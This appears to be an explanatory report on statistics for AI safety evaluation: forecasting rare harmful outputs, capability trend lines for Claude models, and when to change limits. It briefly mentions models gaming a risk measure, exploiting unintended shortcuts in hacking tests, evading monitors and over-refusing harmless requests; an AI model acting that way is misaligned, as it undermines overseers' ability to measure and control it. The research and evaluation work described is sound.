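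The evaluators need a correction if they noticed the hacking test's score of 66 while searching all 200 measurements for anything odd. If they had chosen that test in advance as the one to watch, they can judge the score by the ordinary interval.

### The worst result among millions

A prediction interval describes a typical next result. To set a bound on rare events, people need to know about the worst of many results, and the worst of a million may be far beyond anything in a sample of a thousand. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from.

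One of the three, the Gumbel distribution, applies when high values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. On a suitable scale, each step up makes a result rarer by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 5, then about one in 10,000 should score above 6. A tester who has seen only 1,000 prompts can extend this pattern to estimate the scores a much larger number would produce.

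Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to AI models. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Instead of recording whether a prompt caused a harmful answer, they measured the probability *p* that it would. This still gives useful information when no harmful answer appears, because a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance is closer to causing harm than one with a one-in-a-billion chance. They then proceeded as follows:

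1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). A probability of one in a million becomes about −2.6, and one half becomes about 0.4.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

If the line is log(share) = *a* × score + *b*, one prompt in *n* should score above −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

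To test the method, they used an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers.

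The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Larger samples reduced the average error, which for deployments of 10,000 prompts fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 sampled prompts to about 19 with 1,000.

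Although the error was a factor of 50, most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was less than 0.02. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated many answers to each prompt and checked them for useful information, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also looked at cases where every prompt in the small sample had less than a 50% chance of success but some later prompt had more. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

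They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

Their tests had a large advantage over real life, because the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts from real users that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

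They explain that the method works only if the highest scores keep following a straight line and the small sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second condition is hard to meet. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion requests after release will contain about 100. A line fitted to the harmless prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to those 100.

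Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large one, forecast the worst scores in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They warn that a model might learn to score well on the measure of risk without becoming safer.

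Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change by giving those answers less weight. A harmful answer that the altered model was ten times as likely to give counted as a tenth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the effect of a model's safety training and continued in the same direction, past the original model, until failures were common. They then measured those failures and used them to estimate the rate in the trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Both methods need access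 to the model's internals, which outside testers often don't have.

### When past results mislead

The eight weekly scores in the example came from one model. If they had come from eight different models, the same formulas would measure how unusual the next model's score was only if the eight were independent. They might not be, because AI developers often release several versions of the same underlying model. Suppose the eight were four pairs, each a model and a lightly adjusted copy with nearly the same score. There would then be about four independent results, so the chance that a model from a new family would set a record would be about 1/5, and the 95% prediction interval would extend about 3.6 standard deviations either side of the mean instead of 2.5. An evaluator who counted all eight would be too quick to call the next score unusual.

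Prompts can be related in the same way. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each. They used 30% of the results to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the prompts at random, so versions of the same question almost certainly ended up in both groups. Predicting the worst case among entirely new questions would be harder.

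Their work also shows why safe answers to one wording of a question are weak evidence about another wording. One model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a seemingly harmless change of wording raised the chance to 19%.

Another problem is that the scores may come from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In a bell curve, about two results in a billion lie more than six standard deviations from the average. For distributions in general, the only guarantee is that no more than one in 36 do. Eight scores can't show whether their distribution has a heavy tail, because the results that would reveal it are too rare to appear among them.

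Extreme value theory handles some heavy tails, but the straight-line method does not. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the straight-line method underestimates the maximum when the tail is heavier than exponential and overestimates it when the tail is lighter. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which examines how serious language models' errors are, counts severe errors directly to report how often they occur. Its fitted curves summarised the shape of the distribution but were not reliable for extrapolation. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, heavy-tailed values inside the model mainly led to overestimates of how often rare events occur, which can waste effort on risks that are smaller than they seem.

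Finally, a score depends on the prompt and the tools available to the model. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents cheaply, estimates uncertainty by resampling repeated runs, which captures only the randomness between runs and not the effect of a different set-up. If an engineer had given the model a better code-running tool just before the ninth test in the example, the prediction interval would still be 55.0 to 65.0, but it would describe scores without the tool. A score of 66 would be no evidence that the model itself had changed. A score of 60 could also be misleading, because it would look ordinary even if the tool had added six points and hidden a six-point fall in the model's own performance.

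## Expected ranges when capability keeps changing

Each new AI model tends to outscore the last, so scores from successive models are non-stationary. The error in a range calculated from old scores depends on how the scores are changing.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a developer releases models at regular intervals, and the first eight score 40, 44, 48 and so on up to 68, give or take about a point. A prediction interval calculated without regard to the order of the scores runs from about 29 to 79. This range is almost useless for identifying unusual results. A ninth model that scored 50 would fall inside it despite doing worse than any of the previous five. If the trend simply continued, the eleventh model would score about 80, which is outside the range.

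The remedy is to fit a straight line to the scores and judge each new result by its distance from the line. The prediction interval then becomes:

range = value on the line ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*Sxx*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of past scores around the line, *x* is the new model's position in time, *x̄* is the average position of the old models, and *Sxx* is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The last term widens the range as the forecast moves further beyond the old data. If *s* is one point, the ninth model should score between 68.9 and 75.1 (72 ± 3.1).

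The trend may then continue, or it may break in one of three ways.

| What happens | Next four scores | Distance from the old line |
|---|---|---|
| The steady trend continues | 72, 76, 80, 84 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One-off jump of 6 points | 78, 82, 86, 90 | +6, +6, +6, +6 |
| Slope rises from 4 to 6 points per model | 74, 80, 86, 92 | +2, +4, +6, +8 |
| Spread around the line triples | 75, 72, 81, 79 | +3, −4, +1, −5 |

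After a one-off jump in scores, the old trend line is too low by the same amount for every later model, so the developer can raise it and keep its slope. If the slope itself has changed, the gap keeps growing, and raising the line helps for only a model or two. If scores have become more spread out, the line is still in the right place but the expected range is too narrow, and roughly a third of ordinary results fall outside it. A developer that raised the line after one of the high scores would then find the next low score hard to explain.

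MATILDA's *Change point model*, a guide to statistical methods, writes a change of slope as two separate lines that meet or break at a time τ:

score = *a*₁ + *b*₁ × time + error, before τ
score = *a*₂ + *b*₂ × time + error, from τ onwards

A one-off jump is the special case in which the two slopes, *b*₁ and *b*₂, are equal. The developer needs at least two results after τ to calculate the second slope at all. If the ninth model scores 78, the developer can't tell whether the score reflects a jump, a much steeper slope or a wider spread.

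### Distance from the trend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the AECI, the company's internal version of an index built by the research group Epoch AI. Both versions combine many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a standard form of the theory, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

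chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Because the calculation estimates abilities and difficulties together, it doesn't need results from every model on the same benchmarks. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's public ones.

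Anthropic includes a model in its trend only if the model beat every earlier one. Every point on the line was therefore a record when it appeared, and a new record is no surprise. In the example above, the ninth model would have a better than 99% chance of setting a record if the trend continued, compared with a one in nine chance if the scores had not been changing.

The distance from the line is more informative. The line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rose by about 13.6 points a year. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, that model lay 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview lay 5.8 above it. Dividing by the slope converts these distances into time:

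1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or about one month
5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

So Opus 4.7 was roughly where the trend predicted, and Mythos Preview arrived about five months early.

Adding the new model to the baseline before measuring its distance from the fitted line makes that distance smaller, because the line moves towards the new point. If a result is *e* points from the old line, it is *e* × (1 − *h*) points from the refitted one. For a straight line, *h* is 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*Sxx*, where *n*, *x̄* and *Sxx* include the new point. For the last of nine evenly spaced models, *h* is 0.38, so a distance of 5.8 points shrinks to 3.6. Anthropic's releases weren't evenly spaced, but using their real dates changes the answer only slightly.

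Refitting the line to include the new result also increases the spread around it. If the first eight models had a standard deviation of one point around their line, Mythos Preview would lie 4.6 standard errors above the forecast. After refitting, the standard deviation would be about two points, and Mythos Preview would be only 1.8 standard deviations above the new line. If the next model were also 5.8 points above the original line, it would be just 2.1 points above a line fitted to all ten, and the chart would barely show two large surprises that nobody had explained.

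Anthropic avoided this by keeping a line fitted only to models from before Mythos Preview in its charts of June, July and September 2026. But a model's score can still change, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. In its July card, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1. In its September card, it gave the same model 160.7 and the new Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0. Someone who compared the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would conclude that Mythos 5.1 was slightly weaker, but on the September scale it was 1.3 points stronger. Claude Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points between the same two cards, equal to more than six weeks of progress at the old rate.

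These shifts are well within the stated uncertainty. Anthropic put the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 at 158.2 to 169.0, which spans more than nine months of progress. It calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they mainly measure how much a score depends on which benchmarks are included. That uncertainty matters less when models are compared on the same tests. Anthropic had only 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from the 25 it had used at earlier launches, so it compared the model with two others on those 11 alone. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3.

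### A jump or a new slope

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the company's rate of progress, so it matters which kind of change Mythos Preview represented. In April, Anthropic split its trend at each of three recent models in turn, fitted a line to each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The highest ratio came from splitting the trend at Opus 4.6, where the later slope depends on two models released two months apart. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

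In June, Mythos 5 set a record of 161.3 but was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence against the idea that each model was speeding up work on the next, because that should have widened the gap.

The strength of that evidence depends on how much the gap should have widened. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, a model released two months later should still have been about 5.8 points above the line. The gap should have been just under 8 points if the slope had become 1.86 times as steep, and about 13 points if it had become 4.3 times as steep. The June result was therefore strong evidence against the steepest estimate. It could hardly distinguish the mildest estimate from no change in slope, because those two predictions were only two points apart and the 95% interval for Mythos 5 was eight points wide.

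Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive in July, when Opus 5 became the first model in its class to score clearly above the trend. By September, three more models had stayed about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic concluded that the jump was a one-time upward shift in the whole line.

Two months later, Anthropic revised its view, writing in its card for Mythos 5.2 that the scores are "now better modeled by a change of slope", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in his blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He notes that five points on the index roughly double the chance of success at a task, and that Mythos 5.2 gained almost five points over Mythos 5.1. At the old rate, two months of progress would have added a little over two points.

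The revision doesn't mean the September reading was careless. By November, a one-off jump and a slope 1.86 times as steep predicted scores about seven points apart, so the data could finally provide some evidence about which was right. But the November reading also depends on the newest model, as the April one did, and two or three more models could reverse it again.

The expected range also depends on whose trend is used. *Claude Mythos #3*, an earlier post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale the model broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across all developers, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and this one was narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis meant anything. Mowshowitz guesses that the comparison is sound but that Claude models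 should still be compared with each other, since any weakness that had held down their scores would presumably affect Mythos Preview too. That seems right for detecting a change at one company, but judging whether the world now has a more dangerous model than expected would require the trend across all developers.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A longer record covering many developers gives a better chance of detecting a change of slope. Epoch AI looked for one in four measures of capability:

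- its public capabilities index, extended back to March 2022
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. It then fitted eight curves to each measure.

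| Curve | Formula, where *t* is time | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a single bend if the data justify it | Constant, then possibly a new rate |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up steadily |
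| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not yet used to fit them. It fitted each curve to an early part of the record, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months, a period chosen beforehand. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the data, changed which curve predicted best.

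Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single trend line from 2023 onwards. The best predictor across those three was the reasoning split, which separates models trained to work through a problem at length before answering from other models. Reasoning models' scores jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others', so two of the four kinds of change happened at once. A single trend line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2.

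The test did not show how fast progress is now. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on each measure, and curves that agree over the next six months can differ widely in two years. The test couldn't isolate the cause either, because developers started to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the time they introduced reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for those conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect much of a change.

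The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, which the test could not remove. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to matter, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to draw that line. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty when a redesign changes how often a machine fails. ReliaSoft's *Change of Slope Analysis* describes splitting the record in two and fitting a separate model to each part. The date of the split is either estimated from the data or taken from what the engineers know about the redesign. A date taken from the engineering records is safer, because nobody can move it to improve the fit. If the date comes from the data, it makes sense to check first that two lines fit better than one. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with that check because the apparent change could otherwise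 be a fluke.

### The dispute over flood limits

Hydrologists have argued for years about how to set limits when the future may not resemble the past. Engineers design bridges and levees for floods of a stated rarity, such as a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and estimate the size of those floods from past ones. In 2008 P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". They argued that climate change had altered rainfall and river flow, and that planners should no longer assume by default that rivers vary within fixed bounds.

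Others objected to the proposed solution. Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis answered in 2014 that stationarity was "immortal", and Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby in 2015 that it was "undead". Without denying that rivers change, they argued that a model with a trend has more quantities to estimate, and that a short record may not be enough to estimate them. Rivers also have runs of wet and dry decades, which can look like a trend in 30 years of data and then reverse. Unless scientists understand the cause of a change well enough to predict how it will continue, a changing model can be less reliable than a fixed one.

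Suppose engineers have 30 years of annual floods that vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, and want to estimate the average flood 50 years after the record ends. If there is no trend, the average of the record has a standard error of 0.18σ. A fitted trend line extended 50 years has a standard error of 1.37σ. The trend line is likely to be more accurate only if the true trend is larger than about 0.02σ a year, or one standard deviation every 47 years. If the trend is smaller than that, the engineers will usually get a better estimate by ignoring it, even though it is real.

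Milly's argument applies to AI when the choice is between a flat range and a trend. For eight models spread over two years, with a standard deviation of one point around the line, the break-even slope is about half a point a year, and Anthropic's slope was 13.6 points a year. The critics' argument applies when deciding whether the slope itself has changed, because the record after the supposed break may contain one model, or four, and the extra slope is as poorly known as a river's trend. Epoch AI's results fit this pattern, since adding a trend was essential but the dramatic curves did no better than a pair of straight lines.

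The choice of slope also depends on what the estimate is for. Keeping the old slope is cautious when deciding whether a new result is surprising, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary investigation, but it is reckless when deciding how soon stronger safeguards must be ready. If the November reading is right, a developer that judged Mythos Preview to be a one-off jump would have planned for the next threshold too late.

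### IQ tests and a cut-off of 70

IQ tests illustrate the effect of using an old baseline to determine who falls below a limit. Test makers give a new test to a large sample of people and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of about 70 or below is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability, along with difficulty in everyday life. On a new scale, about 2.3% of people score below 70.

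James Flynn showed in the 1980s that Americans' average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade. People who take a test with a 20-year-old scale therefore average about 106. A score of 70 is then 2.4 standard deviations below the average instead of 2, and only about 0.8% of people fall below it. When the test maker publishes a new version, the share goes back to 2.3%, so nearly three times as many people fall below 70 although nobody's abilities have changed.

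Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci reported in 2003 that American pupils with IQ scores near the cut-off for intellectual disability lost an average of 5.6 points when they were retested on a newer version of the test, and were more likely to be classed as disabled than pupils who retook the old one. IQ scores also matter in American death penalty cases, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disability. Defence lawyers have asked judges to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the test maker set the scale, which would turn a 74 on a 20-year-old scale into a 68. Judges have disagreed about whether to do this. The correction assumes that scores keep rising at a constant rate, but in some countries, including Norway, they have since fallen.

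The IQ cutoff of 70 is a hard case because it looks like a limit based on what people need to be able to do, but it is derived from the population's average score. If the purpose is to find people who need help with daily life, the cutoff should stay at a fixed level of ability, and fewer people should qualify as the average rises. If the purpose is to find the people furthest behind everyone else, the scale needs constant updating. Keeping the cutoff at 70 and replacing the scale every decade or two serves neither purpose, so a person's classification can depend on which edition of the test the psychologist used.

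AI policies that rank models against one another can run into the same problem. Epoch AI's public index placed Opus 4.7 third of 176 models at its release, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* now places it 30th of 240. A rule requiring stronger safeguards for the top 5% of models would have covered it in April but would not cover it now, even though its capability has not changed. A fixed score keeps its meaning better. Anthropic's index permanently assigns Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130 and lets later models score higher, which keeps the drift visible. A developer that wrote such a score into its policy would still have to specify the version of the index.

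### Baselines, expiry dates and recorded forecasts

A longer baseline narrows the expected range but brings in older, less relevant models. If scores have one point of spread around the trend line and releases are evenly spaced, the expected range for the next model is ± 6.8 points when calculated from the last four models, ± 3.1 from eight and ± 2.4 from sixteen. Four models are too few, because Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above the line, would have fallen within the range. Going from eight to sixteen narrows the range only a little and, at Anthropic's pace, would bring in models from as far back as about four years ago, when models worked differently and improved more slowly. Those early scores could flatten the line and make every new model look ahead of trend. Eight to twelve models is probably a sensible compromise, leaving out any that predate a known change in how the developer builds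 its models.

A range also needs an expiry date, although the requirement limit still applies after the range expires. If a developer had set a fixed range of ± 3.1 points around the expected score of its next model, a trend of 13.6 points a year would have raised the expected score to the top of that range in less than three months. A range that follows a trend line lasts longer, but it should also expire when a developer makes a change that results from older models don't cover, such as using a new training method or building a much larger model. Mowshowitz thought it unsurprising that Mythos Preview scored above the trend, because it was larger than earlier Claude models. Anthropic knew the model's size before testing it, so it could have set a separate range, or at least a wider one, in advance.

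The most useful habit is to record a forecast before each test, which takes little effort. The forecast should name the models in the baseline and the version of the index, and give the expected score and its range. It should also give the score expected under each explanation of the last surprise. Before testing Mythos 5, Anthropic could have written down gaps of about 6 points for a one-off jump, 8 for a mildly steeper slope and 13 for a much steeper one. Everyone would then have known in advance that the result could not distinguish the first two explanations, because their forecasts were too close.

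If nobody recorded a forecast, evaluators can partly reconstruct one. Anthropic recalculated its index as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. This guards against mistaking an ordinary advance for a special one. It can't fully remove hindsight, because the people who chose the index, the baseline and the straight-line trend had already seen the scores.

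## Investigating a surprise and choosing a response

A recorded forecast can show that a result is surprising, but not why it happened or whether the pass criterion still protects anyone. For out-of-family behaviour, Leveson and Katz recommend that engineers identify the mechanism and root cause, then set bounds on the worst case, then analyse the performance and safety of the whole system. Only then may they change a requirement. With a check of the measurement added at the start, the procedure is:

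1. Check the measurement.
2. Find the mechanism and root cause.
3. Bound the worst case.
4. Analyse the whole system.
5. Decide whether to keep, tighten, add or widen a criterion.

The order matters because each step uses the answer to the one before. A leak from a worn seal will get worse, while a leak from an overfilled tank will stop, so nobody can say how bad a leak could get without knowing its cause. Leveson and Katz criticize space shuttle engineers for accepting repeated foam shedding without working through these steps, and so without knowing how much damage the next piece could do.

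### Checking an AI score

The most useful record of an AI test is usually the transcript, which contains everything the model wrote and did. For Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), staff read the best, median and worst attempts at a set of machine-learning research tasks, and at least one attempt from each hacking environment. They also used an AI system to look for obvious cheating, and found none. This level of checking is reasonable for an expected result, but if the result is a surprise, evaluators should read every success that contributed to it.

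Reading transcripts can change how a score should be interpreted. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, but two of the solutions used a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges without the shortcut, so they counted both solutions. This was the cautious choice because a high score on this test is a warning sign. On a test where a high score counts in the model's favour, the cautious choice would be to exclude such solutions.

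A high score may also come from contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Evaluators can test this explanation by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score falls, but it is unconfirmed until they do.

The grader, often a program or another AI model, can also be at fault. It may reject a correct answer in an odd format or accept a confident wrong one. People should mark a random sample of the answers themselves, including some from the previous model. If they correct only the new model's marks, the two models' scores will no longer be comparable.

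Finally, the testers may have put more effort into drawing out the capability. When testing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200, so its score could rise sharply without any change in the model. Google also noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro's hacking results had improved a lot since it first reported them, probably because of further training and better software for running the model as an agent.

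Evaluators can check whether the new model is the main cause of a surprising score by running the previous model again with the current set-up. If the previous model's score jumps as well, the new model isn't the main cause. That result is still a concern, because it means the old model was more capable than its evaluators thought when they passed it.

### From the cause to the whole system

A root cause should be specific enough to predict other results, and "it's a stronger model" is too vague for that. If a model has improved at hacking because it learned to read compiled programs, it should also do better on other tasks that need this skill, but not on tasks that don't. Evaluators can test such explanations by removing one tool at a time, or by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

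Developers will often fail to find a full explanation, since researchers can't yet trace most of what a large model does to its internal workings. Applied strictly, Leveson and Katz's procedure would then stop at the second step. A developer can still go on to consider the worst case, but it should leave a wider margin and not loosen anything.

For a dangerous capability, the worst case is what a determined user could get out of the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls for tests with the kinds of tools and computing power that people are likely to combine with the model, and warns that outsiders may put in much more effort than the testers. Harder tests also help in assessing the worst case. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 challenges in a new set that simulated complete attacks. If those 13 were a random sample of such attacks, the formula for a clean record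 gives an upper limit of about 21% on the model's success rate, so it might still complete one in five.

The whole system includes everything that affects whether the capability leads to harm, such as who can use the model, which requests it refuses, how quickly staff would notice misuse and how easily someone could steal the model. Safeguards count only if they work against the new model. A monitor that caught the previous model may miss one that is better at hiding what it does.

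### Keep, tighten, add or widen

| Response | What changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The criterion stays the same, although the developer may still fix the model. | The cause is known, and the limit still prevents the harm it was meant to prevent. |
| Tighten | The limit becomes stricter. | Results that now pass could plausibly cause harm. |
| Add | A new criterion covers something that the old one misses. | There is a route to harm that the old criterion doesn't measure or wasn't set to prevent. |
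| Widen | The limit becomes looser. | The cause is known, the worst case has a bound, and the system is safe at that bound. |

The 200 ppm limit for Compound M is an example of adding a limit. Tightening the old limit of 1,500 ppm instead would have had the same effect on the batches, but it would have hidden that the two limits protect different people.

Leveson and Katz accept several reasons for changing a requirement: the assumptions behind the original analysis were wrong, the limit was tighter than necessary, or a change of materials or process altered the normal variation. The last reason is the weakest because it only explains why the values moved, and the engineers must still show that the new values are safe. Leveson and Katz also allow a waiver, which grants an exception without changing the written limit.

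### Whether widening needs more evidence

Suppose people disagree about whether results in some range are dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that they are, *H* the cost of allowing them if they are dangerous, and *C* the cost of forbidding them if they are safe. Forbidding them is the better choice when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a needless restriction, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5%. The same break-even point applies to tightening and widening a limit, but widening needs far more evidence. A developer should tighten a limit if there is even a 5% chance that it lets through something dangerous, and widen one only if at least 95% sure that the extra results are safe.

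There are also practical reasons to be more cautious about loosening a limit than tightening it. People notice a limit that is too tight because good products fail and their makers complain, but one that is too loose can go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. People who ask for a looser limit also usually have a product waiting to pass.

Needless tightening also does harm, which is easy to leave out of *C*. Google listed refusals of harmless requests among Gemini 2.5 Pro's main safety limitations. Restricting a model that is good at hacking also keeps it from people who defend computers. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google used Gemini 4 Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, then released the model at first only to a group of trusted defenders. Everyone else had to wait for a tool that might have found flaws in their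 own systems. If ordinary results often break a limit, staff also get used to waiving it.

If tightening a limit unnecessarily would do as much damage as widening it wrongly, the break-even probability is 50% and neither direction deserves special treatment. Only the size of the harm, therefore, justifies requiring more evidence to widen a limit than to tighten it. There is a strong case for this with weapons and large cyberattacks, where the harm is so great, but hardly any with spelling mistakes. A developer that tightens a limit on thin evidence can reduce the damage from being wrong by giving the new limit an expiry date, so that somebody has to find better evidence or restore the old limit.

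### Regier's four questions

After a surprise, evaluators also have to decide whether to recalculate the expected range. Wheeler reports four questions that Perry Regier of Dow Chemical used for control limits:

1. Do the data show a distinctly different kind of behaviour from before?
2. Does anyone know the reason for the change?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
4. Do people intend and expect it to continue?

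If all four answers are yes, the engineers recalculate the limits from data collected since the change. If the behaviour hasn't changed, they don't need new limits. If nobody knows the reason for the change, or nobody expects the new behaviour to last, they should look for the cause. If the new behaviour is undesirable, they should remove its cause.

iSixSigma, a website about quality control, gives similar advice but would also recalculate the limits when a process has become worse and nobody can repair it. That makes sense for an expected range, but not for a requirement limit.

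Regier's questions work for a factory that moves from one stable state to another, but a developer of ever stronger AI models could answer yes to all four after every release. Each model behaves differently from the last. The developer knows the reason, which is more computing power or better training. It wants more capable models and expects them to keep coming. It would then recalculate the range after every release, so no model would look unusual for long.

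Each question needs a change to be useful here:

- The first should ask whether the result departs from the trend, since a higher score is normal.
- The answer to the second should be specific enough to predict the results of other tests.
- The third needs a separate answer for each use, because the skill that helps a programmer fix a flaw may help a criminal exploit it.
- The fourth should ask what will continue: a one-off jump or a new slope.

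The advice to use only data collected since the change is also hard to follow when those data come from one model. When a process has moved to a new level but its spread seems unchanged, Wheeler suggests combining the new average with the old spread to start sooner. A developer can do the same with a trend line, provided it treats the resulting range as temporary.

### A rule agreed in advance: the Basel traffic-light test

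Banking regulators have a rule that fixes the response before anyone sees the result. A bank that trades shares, bonds and other assets may use its own model to help calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. Each day the model estimates the 99% value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of a set of international standards, the bank compares these estimates with its results over the past 250 trading days (about a year). A day on which the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception, and a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

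The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone and determines a multiplier for its capital requirement. Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over green | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
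| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | none | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% | 0.03% | 3.0% |

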